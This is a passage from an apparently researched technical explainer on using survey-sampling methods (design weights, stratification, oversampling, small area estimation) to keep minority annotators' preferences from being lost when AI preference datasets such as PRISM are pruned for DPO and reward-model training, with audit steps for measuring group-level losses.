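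Weighting can change an estimate a lot. StatsChat (2016), a statistics blog, describes a study of 200 lung cancer patients and 800 other people in which patients are a hundred times too common. If 180 of the patients and 100 of the others smoked, 28 per cent of the sample are smokers. Giving each patient a hundredth of the weight given to each other person lowers the population estimate to 12.7 per cent.

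### What unequal weights cost

Weights remove the bias but make estimates less precise. In the equal allocation, the 333 people from the majority carry 90 per cent of the total weight, so the result depends mostly on them. Kish's approximation for the effective sample size is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + cv²)

The coefficient of variation (cv) of the weights is their standard deviation divided by their mean. For weights of 2,700, 270 and 30 in equal numbers, cv² is about 1.45, so 1,000 judgements give only as much precision as 407 equally weighted ones. Proportional allocation avoids this loss by making all the weights equal.

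Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, note that the formula assumes roughly constant variance and works best when the groups used for weighting have little to do with the answers. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* also warns that the formula can mislead. With the 20, 50 and 80 per cent preferences assumed above, the exact figure is about 453 for equal allocation. It is about 1,063 for proportional allocation, because stratification removes some of the chance variation of a simple random sample.

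If people's chances of selection are unrelated to their preferences, the unweighted average is already unbiased and weights only add noise. This happens when a team oversamples a demographic group whose members answer like everyone else.

Haziza and Beaumont recall a 1971 example from Basu that shows how badly weighting by selection probability can fail. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The plan gives an average-sized elephant a 99 per cent chance of selection and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. If the average-sized elephant is chosen, the estimator multiplies its weight by 100/99, so the estimate for the whole herd is about the weight of one animal. If any other elephant is chosen, the estimator multiplies its weight by 4,900. Each estimate is absurd, even though the estimates would average out to the correct total over endless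 repetitions.

Statisticians often trim extreme weights. They lower every weight above a limit to that limit, then scale up the other weights to keep the same total. Capping the majority's weights at 2,000 in the equal allocation raises the effective sample size from 407 to about 622. But it moves the estimated share for B from 23.3 to 31 per cent, because the smaller groups now count for too much. If a team has undersampled a small group, the group's few members in the sample carry the largest weights, so trimming reduces their influence first.

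### Units with no chance of selection

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator requires every unit to have some chance of selection. If a unit's selection probability π_k is zero, the unit never enters a sample and its weight, 1/π_k, is undefined.

Rules that keep only the highest-scoring pairs break this requirement. In the earlier 80–20 example, dropping pairs with negative margins removed every choice of B. Weighting the minority's remaining pairs about 2.7 times as heavily as the majority's would restore the minority's share to 20 per cent, but no weight could bring back the choices of B.

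A team could instead combine selection with random sampling. To choose 6,000 pairs from 60,000, for example, it could take the 5,400 highest-scoring pairs and draw 600 at random from the other 54,600. Every pair then has a known chance of selection, but each random pair needs a weight of 91, so the subset describes the full dataset only about as precisely as a simple random sample of 720 pairs would. Taking 3,000 pairs by score and 3,000 at random lowers that weight to 19 and raises the equivalent sample size to about 3,300. The team has to decide how much of the score's benefit to give up for a subset that still represents the discarded data.

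Collecting more data doesn't correct a selection bias that nobody has recorded. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated this on PRISM. They drew artificially biased samples of real ratings, in which answers that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as other answers, then estimated average satisfaction as if the draw had been purely random. The correlation between selection and satisfaction was only 0.029 when they sampled 5 per cent of the data. Yet the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time. Because the researchers knew the selection rates, they could have corrected the estimates with weights. A team that doesn't know the rates would have to guess them, and Kawano and colleagues stress that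 it can't check the guess from the labels alone.

### Finding members of a rare group

All these calculations assume that the team knows who belongs to each group. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) describes sampling as relatively straightforward when a list identifies the group's members and a major challenge otherwise.

The basic solution is screening: contacting many people to find the few who qualify. Finding 100 members of a 1 per cent group takes about 10,000 contacts. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, cite a British survey of disabled people that began by posting questionnaires to 250,000 households. The response rate was 85.6 per cent, but many disabled people may still have been among those who didn't reply.

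Two-phase sampling saves money when it is expensive to confirm that someone belongs to a group. Researchers first use a cheap, imperfect check to sort a large sample into likely and unlikely members, then apply the expensive check mainly to the likely ones. Canada has no list of its Aboriginal population, so Statistics Canada uses the long census form as the first phase. In 2016, that form went to about a quarter of the population. The agency then draws a stratified sample from the people the form identifies.

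Kalton and Anderson report two conditions, from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, under which checking in two stages is worthwhile. The second check should cost at least six times as much as the first, preferably 40 times or more. The proportion of missed members should also be less than a quarter of the group's share of the population. The first condition is easy to meet with preference data. PRISM participants received about £10 each on average, so a screening question costing 10 pence would give a ratio of 100 to 1. For prompts, a keyword search or a classifier costs far less than a human reader.

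The second condition can still allow a survey to miss much of a small group. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts concern a rare subject, and a keyword search finds 800 of them. The 200 missed prompts are only 0.2 per cent of the total, within Deming's limit, but they are a fifth of the group. They may also be the most distinctive, because a list of keywords would miss idioms such as those Hausa speakers use for self-harm. If the team samples only the flagged prompts, the missed ones have no chance of selection. Drawing 1,000 of the unflagged prompts as well would give them a chance, but would find only about two of them.

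Surveys can also sample more heavily where a rare group is concentrated. If screening and a full interview cost the same, the best ratio between the sampling rates in two strata is √(P₁/P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the group's shares of the two strata's populations. Kalton and Anderson calculate the benefit for a group that makes up 5 per cent of a population. If one tenth of the population contains 80 per cent of the group, the best plan samples that tenth at six times the rate of the rest and halves the variance of estimates about the group. If the stratum where the group is most concentrated contains a twentieth of the population and only 20 per cent of the group, the variance falls by 6 per cent. The gain is also smaller when interviews cost more than screening. If they cost ten times as much, the reduction in variance in the first example falls from 50 to 24 per cent.

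Some surveys skip areas where a group is rare. This biases the results if members there differ from members elsewhere, as Muslims in a mostly Christian city might differ from Muslims in a mostly Muslim one. Other surveys use snowballing, in which members recruit people they know. This reaches very rare groups but tends to miss isolated members. Researchers also can't calculate design weights, because they don't know each person's chance of being selected.

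### Overlapping groups and too many strata

People belong to many groups at once, but strata can't overlap, so surveys usually make each combination of groups a stratum. Zaslavsky, Williams and Cleary (1999) dealt with overlapping groups in a survey of physicians who worked with several health plans but could each answer questions about only one. The number of physicians with each combination of plans limited how many answers the survey could get about any single plan.

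The number of strata grows quickly as traits are combined. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 strata, more than the 1,000 places in the sample. Keto and Pahkinen put the natural lower limit at two units per stratum, because a single unit gives no information about variation within it. Even at that minimum, the 420 combinations of 14 harms and 30 languages would use 840 of the 1,000 places. Combining traits also makes it more likely that someone is recorded in the wrong stratum. If each of four screening questions is answered correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 81 per cent of people get all four right.

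A team therefore has to choose the few groups it most wants to protect and merge the others. Setting a separate quota for each trait, as the lottery panel drawn from PRISM did, keeps the number of groups from multiplying but doesn't guarantee that any particular combination of traits is represented. Molefe and Clark expect that an educated guess about which groups will matter will improve a design, even if other needs emerge later.

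Overlapping recruitment lists are easier to handle, because the team only needs to know which people are on both lists. If a person has a 2 per cent chance of selection through one website and, independently, a 3 per cent chance through another, the combined chance is 2 + 3 − 0.06, or 4.94 per cent. The design weight is the inverse of that chance, about 20.

### Choosing annotators and choosing pairs

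A team can use all these methods to recruit more annotators from a small group before labelling starts, but it first has to decide whom the annotators should represent. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) liken datasets that record people's own beliefs to surveys. They estimate that representing the range of beliefs about each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One project they cite collected labels from 641 people, but on only 15 items.

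Design weights are harder to justify when a team recruits people through sites such as Prolific. People volunteer for these sites, so nobody knows what chance a member of the public had of joining. Weights can correct for how the team drew people from the site's pool, but not for who joined it.

Once labelling is finished, the full dataset is the population being sampled, and the team can set each pair's exact chance of selection. Weights can then restore the balance of the full dataset, including any existing bias. But the team can't add annotators to a group that has too few. PRISM has 1,394 annotators, so a 10 per cent sample split equally among three groups would need about 46 from each, while a group that makes up 1 per cent of annotators has only 14.

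A subset can still keep more of what those 14 people said. In two-stage sampling, a pair's inclusion probability is the annotator's chance of selection multiplied by the pair's chance once the annotator is selected. A team that wants 5,775 of PRISM's 57,750 pairs could keep all 580 pairs from the small group and draw 5,195 from everyone else. Compared with a proportional draw, this takes about 9 per cent fewer pairs from everyone else and raises the group's effective sample size from about 50 to 192. Both effective sample sizes assume the same correlation between one person's judgements as before (ρ = 0.05). Kalton, Brick and Lê warn in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* against automatically applying one survey's design effect to another, so a team should estimate its own.

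Repeated judgements by one person are less of a problem for rare subjects than for rare annotators. Kalton and Anderson show that clustering does little harm to a small group spread evenly across the clusters. If each annotator supplies about one pair on a rare subject, those pairs come from many people, so sampling whole annotators loses little more information about the subject than sampling individual pairs.

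Teams already stratify test questions in a similar way. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) compare methods for shortening AI benchmarks. One method draws the same number of questions from each subject, give or take one, and needs no weights if the final score counts every subject equally. They found it the simplest, though it can produce large errors.

Neyman allocation could be more useful for choosing prompts than for protecting annotators, because it gives more places to subjects people disagree on. If people were divided 95 to 5 on nine tenths of the prompts and 60 to 40 on the rest, it would give the disputed prompts about 20 per cent of the places, twice their share of the data. A small subset chosen by largest margin could leave them out entirely, as in the earlier example.

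## Do weights, quotas and group objectives protect small groups in training?

Design weights make a survey estimate right on average, but in training, the objective also determines what the model does when annotators disagree. A subset can therefore hold a small group's preferences in exactly the right proportion and still produce a model that never gives the answers the group prefers. Researchers have tried quotas, weights and objectives that favour the worst-off group. The main test of quotas on real preference pairs did not report results by group, and the experiments that track a shrinking minority used simulated preferences.

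### A lottery for places in the training data

Sana and colleagues drew their panel of 145 PRISM annotators with LEXIMIN, a procedure designed for citizens' assemblies. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, aiming to bring each category within a tenth of its share of US adults. No panel larger than 145 could meet all the quotas. Many panels can meet such quotas, so LEXIMIN picks one by lottery. It sets the odds to make the lowest chance any annotator has of being selected as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. Annotators with the same characteristics get the same chance.

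Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways. They drew one panel and trained only on its pairs. Separately, they kept everyone's pairs and weighted each annotator by their chance of selection:

weighted loss = sum of π_i × L_i / sum of π_i

Here π_i is annotator i's chance of selection, and L_i is the average DPO loss on that annotator's pairs. The formula multiplies by π_i because it represents how much the annotator should count, whereas a design weight divides by the chance of selection.

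They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version, on all the pairs without weights, and on the pairs from 230 annotators in PRISM's census-matched US sample. The test used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times. The last column of the table shows how many of the other four models each model beat on average. The number of passes follows from the sizes of the datasets.

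| Training data | Annotators | Pairs | Passes over the data | Other models beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| All pairs, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All pairs, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the unweighted model, the panel's model won 61.8 per cent of the time and the weighted model won 52.0 per cent. The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

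### Why did the panel beat the weights?

A representative tenth of the data seems to have worked better than the whole. But Sana and colleagues prove that the panel's loss, averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, equals the weighted loss. On average, both methods therefore represent the same mix of annotators, so representativeness alone can't explain why the panel won 61.8 per cent of comparisons and the weighted run 52.0. Even the smaller gain may not come from representativeness alone, because the weighted run also stopped prolific annotators from counting for more than others, which the unweighted run did not.

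Repetition may explain part of the gap. Every run had 3,538 training steps, so the model trained on each of the panel's pairs about 20 times but on each pair in the full dataset only twice. Both models trained on small subsets beat both models trained on the full dataset, as expected if repetition helped. Sana and colleagues shortened the panel's run to 2,200 steps, so that the model moved about as far from its starting point as the full-data models did. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, but the model still trained on each of the panel's pairs about 12 times. Training for the same number of steps on data from 145 annotators drawn without quotas would separate the effect of repetition from that of representation, but the paper reports no such comparison.

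Luck may also have played a part, because the 61.8 per cent comes from only one panel of annotators. Its published margin of error, about 1.6 points either way, covers the choice of questions but not the choice of annotators. In the original PRISM study, random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which model was best.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from the US part of PRISM, yet its model beat the one trained on the US sample 57.6 per cent of the time. If closeness to US opinion had produced the result, the model trained on the US sample should have done better. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so its interpretation of the principles affects every score.

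None of the results measure how any group fared. The 75 principles summarise what a cross-section of Americans supported, and a model could follow them better on average while serving a small group worse. Under the quotas, a group that makes up 1 per cent of US adults would get only one or two of the 145 places, too few to reveal a preference unless it is lopsided.

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the paper, adds other panel sizes and a second dataset, and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The panel still did best on PRISM, but weighting became more competitive where choosing a panel meant discarding much better data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) experimented with juries of simulated PRISM annotators and found that both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially, especially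 when the jurors disagreed.

### Copying the labels of missing annotators

A simpler correction is to copy the labels of under-represented annotators. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators, then scale and round the results to get the number of copies of each label. If a group makes up half the population but a third of the annotators, each of its labels appears twice and everyone else's appears once.

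They tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets that real annotators had labeled for offensive language and hate speech. From these labels they simulated two equally common types of people, one more likely to object to a tweet than the other, and varied the size of the gap between them. They then trained classifiers on a balanced set of labels, on sets with too few labels from the type more likely to object, and on a set that PAIR had repaired.

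With PAIR, the classifier's predicted probabilities for offensive language matched the share of people who objected about as closely as they did with balanced labels. The unbalanced sets did worse as the gap between the two types grew. But F1, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts, was much the same for every set. For hate speech, which accounted for only 17 per cent of labels, PAIR brought no overall improvement, though there were signs of improvement on tweets that divided people roughly evenly.

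A correction that shifts probabilities without changing verdicts is useful for a model that reports how divided people are. It does less for a chatbot that always gives its most probable answer. Copying labels also adds no new information. Doubling three of nine labels produces 12 rows, but by Kish's formula these are equivalent to eight independent labels, fewer than the nine collected. If a cut leaves 58 pairs from a group of 14 people, copying each pair ten times also repeats those people's quirks ten times.

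The simulation's conditions favoured PAIR because annotator type was the only systematic source of disagreement. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if it uses characteristics related to the labels. Demographics usually predict individual judgements poorly, so a correction based on them would probably achieve less with real annotators.

### Do weights lose their effect in large models?

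Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training, but the effect fades with further passes over the data if the network can fit all its training examples. Two common techniques, L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalisation, restored some of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes how models trained with different weights approach similar solutions in the long run.

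The DPO loss suggests when weights on preference pairs should lose their effect. Training lowers a pair's loss by raising its margin, and a sufficiently flexible model can give every pair a large margin as long as no pairs contradict each other. All the losses are then close to zero, so multiplying one of them by 10 changes almost nothing. But if annotators with a total weight of 3 choose answer A over answer B, and annotators with a total weight of 1 choose B over A, no margin gives both groups a low loss. The margin that minimizes the total loss is log(3/1), or about 1.1, however long training lasts, and it changes when the weights change.

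The effect of weights should therefore last on comparisons that several people judged and fade on those only one person judged. Each of PAIR's tweets had at least nine labels, but PRISM has one annotator per conversation, so the effect could fade there. This may have contributed to the gap between Sana and colleagues' two methods, since a model can eventually fit a pair with a small weight but not a pair it never sees. However, training made only two passes over the data, which left little time for the effect to fade. Byrd and Lipton's work also predates DPO, and nobody appears to have repeated it with preference pairs.

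*Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* reports a large effect from weights on PRISM. Separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel, were trained only on the pairs that a general reward model gets wrong, about a third of each country's total. Without weights, these models predicted 46.9 per cent of their country's test choices on average, which is worse than guessing. With weights, they predicted 62.7 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for models trained on all of a country's pairs without weights. This small advantage comes entirely from Mexico. When Mexico is excluded, the weighted models average 61.9 per cent and the models trained on all the pairs average 62.3 per cent.

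These weights shrink as the general model scores the annotator's rejected answer further above the preferred one, so a pair with a margin of −1 gets a weight of 0.37 and a pair with a margin of −3 gets 0.05. This reduces the influence of malformed or abusive answers that someone happened to prefer, but it also reduces the influence of a country's most distinctive sincere choices. The weights were not meant to restore anyone's share, and much of the recovery may come from smaller weights keeping the new model closer to the general one.

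The same experiments show that distinctive preferences are hard to learn, even when each country has its own reward model trained on all of that country's pairs. On test choices that the general model got wrong, these models were right only 27 per cent of the time, though some of those choices were surely mistakes rather than real preferences.

### Why one model can still follow the majority

Weights and quotas change how many votes a group has, but not how training settles a disagreement. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give the example of two answers with almost equal support. Reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model produces a model that always gives the slightly more popular answer. DPO's penalty softens this effect. If 51 per cent of people prefer A, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer and fits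 the votes exactly with β = 0.1 gives A about 60 per cent of the time.

The alternative is to change the training objective. Suppose again that 80 per cent of people prefer A and 20 per cent prefer B, equally strongly. The table shows how often people would get the answer they prefer under three objectives. The figures are derived, and the last two rows ignore any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

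| Objective | Model gives A | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit all votes with one score (DPO, β = 0.1) | almost always | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Match each answer's support | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Maximise the lowest group's average score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Protecting the minority lowers the overall figure in both cases, so a team that reports only an average will see a loss. The last objective would give the same 50–50 split even if the minority were 1 per cent of the population, so a team that uses it is choosing to count groups equally, whatever their size.

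### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward model can't align a language model with groups whose preferences differ, and proposes the objective in the table's last row. It trains one reward model for each group on that group's pairs. The language model then learns to maximise:

the lowest, over all groups, of (average score from the group's reward model − β × distance from the reference model)

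Identifying the worst-off group requires comparing one group's scores with another's, but preference pairs show only the differences between scores within a group. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but could change which group appears worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the published version of a paper on a related method, and rely on restricting the form of the reward models to make the groups comparable.

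A small group also has few pairs to train its own reward model on. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, note that the error bound for such a model is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's number of pairs. A group that supplies 1 per cent of the data therefore has a bound about ten times as large as one based on the whole dataset. Keeping only a random tenth of the data then roughly triples the group's bound, even though its retention ratio is 1.

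An alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's pairs to learn a set of features that people may care about, such as brevity or correctness. Each group then gets its own mixture of those features. A small group's pairs only have to determine the mixture, which takes less data than learning a whole reward model from scratch. The method doesn't have this advantage for a preference that has nothing in common with anyone else's.

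Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks with simulated groups. In one, a small model continued IMDb film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority wanted them mainly positive but also short. In the other, a model solved school maths problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted a detailed explanation built around guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained with the groups' true scoring rules reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

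| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |

On reviews, as the minority's share dropped from 20 to 1 per cent, its score fell by 12 per cent with MaxMin and by 5 per cent with SharedRep. On maths, MaxMin did better than SharedRep for minorities of 15 and 20 per cent but much worse for smaller ones. With a 5 per cent minority, MaxMin's answers beat those of the model trained on the true scores 5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for SharedRep's.

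The maths results are erratic, however. Both methods worked better for a 1 per cent minority than for a 5 per cent one, which is odd if more data helps. The published error ranges are only 0.002 to 0.004 and probably don't include the variation between training runs. The researchers also built some similarity into each pair of groups, which SharedRep needs. Real groups may have less in common, and a team would first have to know which annotators belong to which group.

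### What a team can learn from knowing who judged what

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people's preferences differ, DPO's implied scores rank answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another answer drawn from the dataset, so the ranking depends on which other answers the dataset contains.

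In one of their examples, half the population gives three answers scores of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average score. DPO ranks it highest if the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives in the dataset, but ranks the first answer highest if that share is 4 per cent. Cutting the dataset could cause such a reversal by removing more of one kind of answer than another, even if every group kept its share of the pairs.

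To see how common this might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking of options for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. The estimates were based on real people's opinions, but about survey options rather than chatbot answers.

They argue that a single model should instead maximise the average score across people, and prove that nobody can learn this average from anonymous pairs. Suppose 60 per cent of recorded choices favour A. Anonymous data can't show whether everyone leans slightly toward A, by 0.41, or whether 82 per cent lean toward A by 1 and 18 per cent lean toward B by 5. In the second case, the average score slightly favours B.

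Researchers can tell these cases apart by having each person judge the pair twice, independently. If everybody has the same slight leaning, a person will choose A both times 36 per cent of the time. If opinion is divided, this rises to 44 per cent, because people tend to repeat their choices. Shirali and colleagues use such links between one person's judgements to estimate how much preferences vary across people, then correct the DPO loss for that variation. In a small artificial environment, the correction moved the model toward the answers with the highest average score.

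A deep cut can destroy these links. If every annotator starts with 41 pairs, a random 10 per cent of PRISM's pairs would leave about 93 per cent of annotators with at least two, but a random 1 per cent would leave only about 6 per cent with that many. Sampling annotators and keeping all their pairs would preserve the links but, as the earlier calculations showed, could miss small groups. The links also can't be used if the team deletes the annotators' ID numbers.

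A team can recover the best model exactly by training only on unanimous pairs, provided that one member of every type of person judges each pair and the types are equally common. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that reaches the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. If two types lean toward opposite answers by 1 in log-odds, they agree by chance on about 39 per cent of pairs, and those pairs split evenly between A and B. Discarding disagreements harms neither type here because each has one vote on every pair. When annotators are a random mix, as in HelpSteer3, the same filter mostly keeps the majority's choices.

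In a test on HH prompts with three simulated types who wanted long, short or medium-length text, the model agreed with the true average in 71.7 per cent of cases, up from 67.4 per cent. But the researchers redrew the simulated labels until all three types agreed, so the test left out the data loss that the method would normally cause. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical, but a small group's reward model would again have few pairs to train on.

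The average also does not guarantee that a minority is protected. It protects the 18 per cent in the example because they care five times as much as everyone else. A small group with preferences of ordinary strength would still be outvoted. Shirali and colleagues reject the MaxMin objective because different sets of scores can explain the same choices but produce different results under it. But they accept that a policymaker might have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

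### Proportional answers without group labels

Kim and colleagues try to make a model give each answer about as often as people rank it first, without knowing who belongs to which group. Someone whose favourite answer is B will choose B in every comparison that includes it, so the share of people who favour B can't exceed the smallest share who choose B over any other answer. The method calculates this limit for every answer and sets the model's probabilities in proportion to the limits.

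Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 30 per cent rank them B, A, C, and 10 per cent rank them C, A, B. When each answer is compared with each of the others in turn, the lowest share of people preferring it is 70 per cent for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. Dividing these figures by their total of 110 gives probabilities of about 64, 27 and 9 per cent, close to the 60, 30 and 10 per cent of people who rank each answer first.

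Kim and colleagues measure success by dividing each answer's probability by the share of people who rank it first, and they report the lowest result. This works like a retention ratio for the trained model, with 1 as the ideal. They prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M, where M is the number of possible answers, so the limit for ten answers is 0.2.

In their experiments, the method made results more proportional but could lower the win rate. When recommending from 20 films, standard reinforcement learning beat a random choice 78 per cent of the time but scored zero for proportionality. Their method did so 60 per cent of the time and scored 0.49. With a language model and ten possible favourite colours, it scored only 0.09, while DPO scored zero. On more realistic prompts, where GPT-4.1 simulated groups with different tastes in style, it scored 0.50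 and DPO scored 0.38, with almost equal win rates.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also needs no group labels or annotator IDs. Its method trains several reward functions together, so that the share of functions that score one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer that answer. The paper proves that a small set of functions can represent varied preferences accurately. But if a team used ten equally weighted functions, the smallest share they could represent would be 10 per cent, so a 1 per cent minority would usually have no function that reflects its preferences.

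Errors in the disagreement data also affect methods that infer groups from it. Kim and colleagues assume that everyone follows a fixed ranking, but in the earlier 80–20 example people sometimes chose against their own leaning. The method would give B 36 per cent of the time in that example, and never if a filter had first removed every pair with a negative margin.

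## How can a team find out whose preferences its subset has lost?

A team that has cut a preference dataset can count how many judgements each group lost, then test whether the loss changed the trained model. Counting is quick if the records exist, but testing is harder because the groups most at risk have the fewest judgements to use. Nobody appears to have published a full audit like this for a pruned preference dataset, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

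### Counting what the cut removed

The audit starts before the dataset is cut, when the team gives every annotator a random ID, attaches it to each pair they judge, and keeps a table of the annotators' attributes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting this information because it lets a team balance assignments between groups and later reweight the data to match a population. Before any filter or scoring model uses the data, the team should also set aside a random sample of each group's judgements for testing.

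After the cut, the team computes each group's retention ratio, once for pairs and once for people. The ratio is exact, but the team still has to check whether chance could explain it. Suppose a selection rule keeps 10 per cent of PRISM's 57,750 pairs, including 35 of the 580 from a group of 14 people. That is 6 per cent of the group's pairs, so its retention ratio is 0.60. A random draw of pairs would usually keep between 44 and 72 of the group's pairs, so 35 looks too low to be chance.

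However, a selection rule may keep or drop many of one person's pairs together, for example because that person always prefers short answers. If the correlation in survival among each person's pairs is ρ = 0.05, the expected range widens to between 34 and 82 pairs, and 35 falls just inside it. A team can avoid guessing ρ by shuffling the group labels among the annotators many times and recomputing the ratio each time. Prabhakaran and colleagues used the same technique to test agreement within groups. With 20 groups and a 95 per cent range, about one group will fall outside its range by chance.

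A group's view can be lost even when its overall ratio is near 1, as the 80–20 example showed. The team should repeat the count for the topics where a group differs from everyone else, and check how many of the surviving pairs record the choice the group favours.

One useful check is to count the annotators who have no pairs left in the subset, which requires no data on their attributes. If every PRISM annotator had 41 pairs, a random 10 per cent draw of pairs would leave about 19 of the 1,394 annotators with none. If a selection rule that kept the same number of pairs left 100 annotators with none, it would be removing particular people, whatever group they belonged to. Some of them might be careless annotators, so the team would need to look at their answers before drawing a conclusion.

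### Training on the subset and on random subsets

Next, the team trains one model on the selected subset and others on random subsets of the same size, with the same number of training steps. Comparing the selected subset only with the full dataset would mix the effect of selection with the effect of having less data. Several random subsets are better than one because a single draw may favour a group by chance. If the subset is 10 per cent of the data, training on it and three random ones takes about 40 per cent of the computation of one run on the full dataset, so the audit uses some of the computation that the smaller dataset saves.

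The team then scores each model separately for each group on the judgements it set aside, which must be unfiltered. In the 80–20 example, dropping pairs with negative margins leaves only choices of A, so a model that always prefers A would score 100 per cent for both groups on filtered test data. On unfiltered data, it would score about 73 per cent for the majority and 27 per cent for the minority.

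*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gives an example of scoring by group. Elle took seven published reward models, turned their scores for the possible answers to each question into probabilities, and compared these with how often each demographic group chose each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For PRISM participants as a whole, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the reward model, and the choice of model affected the match more than the choice of group did. But on OpinionQA, the groups tended to rank in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

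A group that scores poorly after a cut may have scored poorly before it. The audit should therefore compare each group's score under the model trained on the full dataset with its score under the model trained on the subset, instead of comparing groups with each other.

### When a group has too few judgements

Suppose the team sets aside the judgements of seven of the group's 14 members, about 290 pairs. With ρ = 0.05, these are equivalent to about 96 independent judgements. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20 per cent of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 4.5 percentage points, so the team could reliably detect only a loss of about 9 points or more. Setting aside all 14 members' judgements would lower this threshold to about 6 points but leave none for training.

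Small area estimation deals with this problem by using results from other groups. Statisticians developed it for surveys that are large overall but include few people from each district. Its standard model, which Fay and Herriot published in 1979, has two parts:

z_i = θ_i + e_i, where e_i has variance d_i

θ_i = prediction_i + v_i, where v_i has variance σ²

Here z_i is the measured result for group i, θ_i is the true value, and e_i is sampling error. The prediction comes from a regression fitted to all the groups, and v_i is how far the group truly departs from it. The best estimate of θ_i combines the measurement and the prediction:

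estimate = γ_i × z_i + (1 − γ_i) × prediction_i, where γ_i = σ² / (σ² + d_i)

The weight γ_i is close to 1 for a precisely measured group and close to 0 for a noisily measured one. Suppose a team audits many groups and predicts that each loses 2 points of accuracy from selection, with true losses varying around that prediction with a standard deviation (σ) of 3 points. Two of the groups have a measured loss of 10 points.

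| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error | 1 point | 4.5 points |
| 95% range from the group's own data | 8 to 12 | 1 to 19 |
| Weight on the measurement (γ) | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Fay-Herriot estimate | 9.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 95% range after shrinkage | 7.3 to 11.1 | −0.4 to 9.4 |

If the model's assumptions hold, the adjustment reduces the typical error in the small group's estimate from 4.5 to 2.5 points. Most groups with a noisy measured loss of 10 points would have lost less than that.

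*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method for groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as older women of one ethnicity. It reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

### How shrinkage can hide the loss

If the small group in the table really lost 10 points, the adjusted estimate misses more than half of the loss, and its range includes zero. The adjustment would therefore hide a loss that the team would have noticed in the group's own data.

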